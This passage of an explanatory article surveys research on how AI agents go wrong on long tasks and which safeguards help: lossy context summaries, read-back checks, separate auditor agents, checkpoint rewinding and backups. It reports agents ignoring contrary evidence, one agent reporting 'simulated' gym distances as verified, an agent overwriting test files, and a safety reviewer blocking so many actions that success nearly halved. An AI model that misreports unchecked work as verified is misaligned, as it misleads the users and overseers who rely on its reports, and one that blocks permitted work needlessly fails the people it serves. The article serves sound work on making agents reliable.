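| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
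| An agent mentioned it but carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

In one run, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 60 of the 68 runs, agents had the evidence and ignored it, so more observations alone would probably not have helped.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. The choice of runs partly explains this result, because a run in which the agent fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. In successful runs on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, agents corrected most of their wrong conclusions.

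Wang and colleagues then judged which safeguards could have caught each error. They judged that an independent judge that reads the unused evidence could have caught it in 74 percent of runs, a fixed statement of the task in 67 percent, and re-checking beliefs against the environment in 43 percent. They did not rerun the agents with these safeguards. A single model, Claude, did the annotation, and no human checked its labels. In the runs that had earlier human labels, Claude's choice of where the error began was within one step of those labels 59 percent of the time.

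### What a summary loses

When their context fills up, coding agents often continue from a compacted summary, and everything they do next builds on any error in it. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on 200 tasks: 79 in web research, 96 in coding and 25 in office work.

They chose tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped one successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then summarized the history in about a tenth of its length. A fixed agent continued from the summary, with the files as they were when the run was stopped and only as many actions as the original run had left.

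The agent finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 percent with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best result. The summaries may not account for all of the loss, because a task that the agent solves 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of passing the three-run test, and the limit on actions leaves little room for a slower solution.

The effect of a summary depended on where the agent's progress was stored:

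| Point of the cut | Web research with summary | Coding with summary | Coding with current files but no summary | Coding with original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A later summary has more to preserve in web research than in coding, because web research progress is mostly in the history, while much of a coding agent's progress is in files it can check. When their history was first cut, coding agents did about as well without a summary as with one.

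Chen and colleagues also compared failed runs with and without particular mistakes in the summary. When a summary left out a critical fact, the agent repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often. When it distorted the goal or a constraint, the agent committed to something without verifying it 10.5 points more often. A missing fact may therefore lead the agent to waste actions, and a false one may remove its reason to check. These are correlations among failed runs, and one summary could contain several mistakes, so they do not prove that each mistake caused the behaviour linked to it.

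### Reading back the result of each action

The simplest remedy is to compare the result of an action with what the agent expected. For a file move, the procedure could be:

1. Before acting, write down the expected result, such as "the new folder exists and is empty".
2. Run the command.
3. Use a separate command to read the actual state of the disk.
4. Stop if the two differ. Otherwise, move one file and check that it arrived with its contents intact.
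5. Move the rest with a setting that refuses to overwrite existing files, then compare the number of files with the number before the move.

Checking adds little work if the agent checks only the steps that other steps depend on. Creating a folder and moving 20 files into it takes 21 commands, so checking once that the folder exists adds about 5 percent. Checking after every command would double the number of commands.

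Reading back a command's result would probably have saved Gupta's files, but it comes too late when one command deletes everything. Such a command needs a preview, like the one Auriga shows before a robot arm moves. Reading back also doesn't reveal a misunderstood request, since the agent may find what it expected in a folder the user never wanted. An agent may also see a mismatch and ignore it, as happened in many of the 95 failed runs.

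Users can also review commands. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Code has settings that make it ask permission before chosen actions, but some coders let it decide more on its own, partly to save time. Review prevents an error only if the user spots it, and a misplaced quotation mark in a long command is easy to miss.

### Having another agent audit the work

An agent that checks its own work may overlook its errors because of the self-correction blind spot. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, instead divide a task among three roles, usually played by the same model in separate contexts. Each round works as follows:

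1. A manager reads a record of what is done and what remains, then defines one subtask and how to tell when it is complete. It cannot access the computer.
2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context and writes a short report.
3. An auditor inspects the files, programs or screen, without permission to change the result. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning or history.
4. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it.

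The executor's claim that it created a folder would therefore not enter the record until the auditor had found the folder.

Results with the model Qwen 3.7-Plus were:

| Test | Standard setup | With audits | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 computer tasks | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |

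The WeaveBench comparison is the most informative because both versions used the same model and coding agent. On OSWorld, the new harness could also use the command line, while the standard setup took one screen action at a time. All three comparisons test separate planning, fresh contexts and audits together, so they don't show how much the audits contributed.

In one WeaveBench task, the standard agent noticed that a dialog box had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the record listed the evidence still missing, and later executors collected it. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

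Audits can reduce token use when the model is stronger. On 17 game tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used a third fewer tokens with audits (11.1 million per task compared with 16.5 million) and scored higher, while Qwen used more than three times as many. Audits also take time. The harness allows up to 25 rounds, each with 30 minutes for the executor and 5 minutes each for the manager and auditor, so a task could run for almost 17 hours.

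The auditor checks the work only after the executor has finished, so if a single subtask included both creating the folder and moving the files, the files would be gone before the audit. Ma and colleagues also note that an audit can detect a wrong result but cannot give the model an ability it lacks. Because the auditor is usually the same model as the executor, both may misunderstand the task in the same way.

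### Going back to an earlier state

If a mistake has already changed the files, the agent can sometimes return to a point before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its working folder before every decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness restores the files and the context and adds the note, and the agent continues from there.

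Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program returned the first unmet requirement.

| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Agent continues, and a safety model can block any action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Agent starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
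| Agent can return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The safety model nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, so reviewing every action in advance can do more harm than good if the reviewer blocks too many of them.

One task resembled the Gemini incident. After repairing a software library, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. When it continued from there, it made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. Starting over restored the files but lost the repairs. With checkpoints, the agent went back to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and completed the task.

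Restoring only part of the state was often worse than continuing without restoring anything. When the harness restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent when it continued. The agent's history no longer matched the disk, much as Gemini's belief about the folder didn't match the actual folder. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9 percent, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2 percent.

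The note matters because it can change the agent's plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state alone would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same bad plan again.

The advantage was smaller on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where checkpoints raised the success rate from 78.7 to 83.1 percent, or four more tasks out of 89. Both tests also included a program that detected errors in the agent's work and reported them, which Gemini did not have. Without that feedback, an agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded has no reason to go back.

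AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, and it skips some of those, such as files containing passwords. It cannot undo a sent email or a change to an outside service. Rewinding can make such errors worse, because an agent that no longer has a record of a payment may make it again unless the note includes it. Zhuang and colleagues do not report how many tokens or how much time the checkpoints use.

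### Backups the agent cannot change

Backups can restore files even if neither the agent nor its harness noticed the error, but only if the agent's account cannot change or delete them. A copy on the same disk might not survive a system-wide deletion, and a folder that synchronises automatically might copy the deletion too. A separate account or service should therefore make the backups and keep several versions. Someone should occasionally restore a few files to check that the backups work.

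Scheduled backups use no tokens, but they take storage and some time to set up. If backups run hourly and the latest one succeeded, a deletion destroys at most an hour of work. It makes sense to take an extra copy just before a large move or deletion to protect the work done since the last backup.

Backups are less reliable against errors that nobody notices. If the owner keeps seven daily copies and doesn't notice that an agent has corrupted a spreadsheet, after a week every copy will contain the corrupted version. Keeping one copy a month for a year would cover a longer period at little extra cost, but restoring an old copy also discards the correct changes made since.
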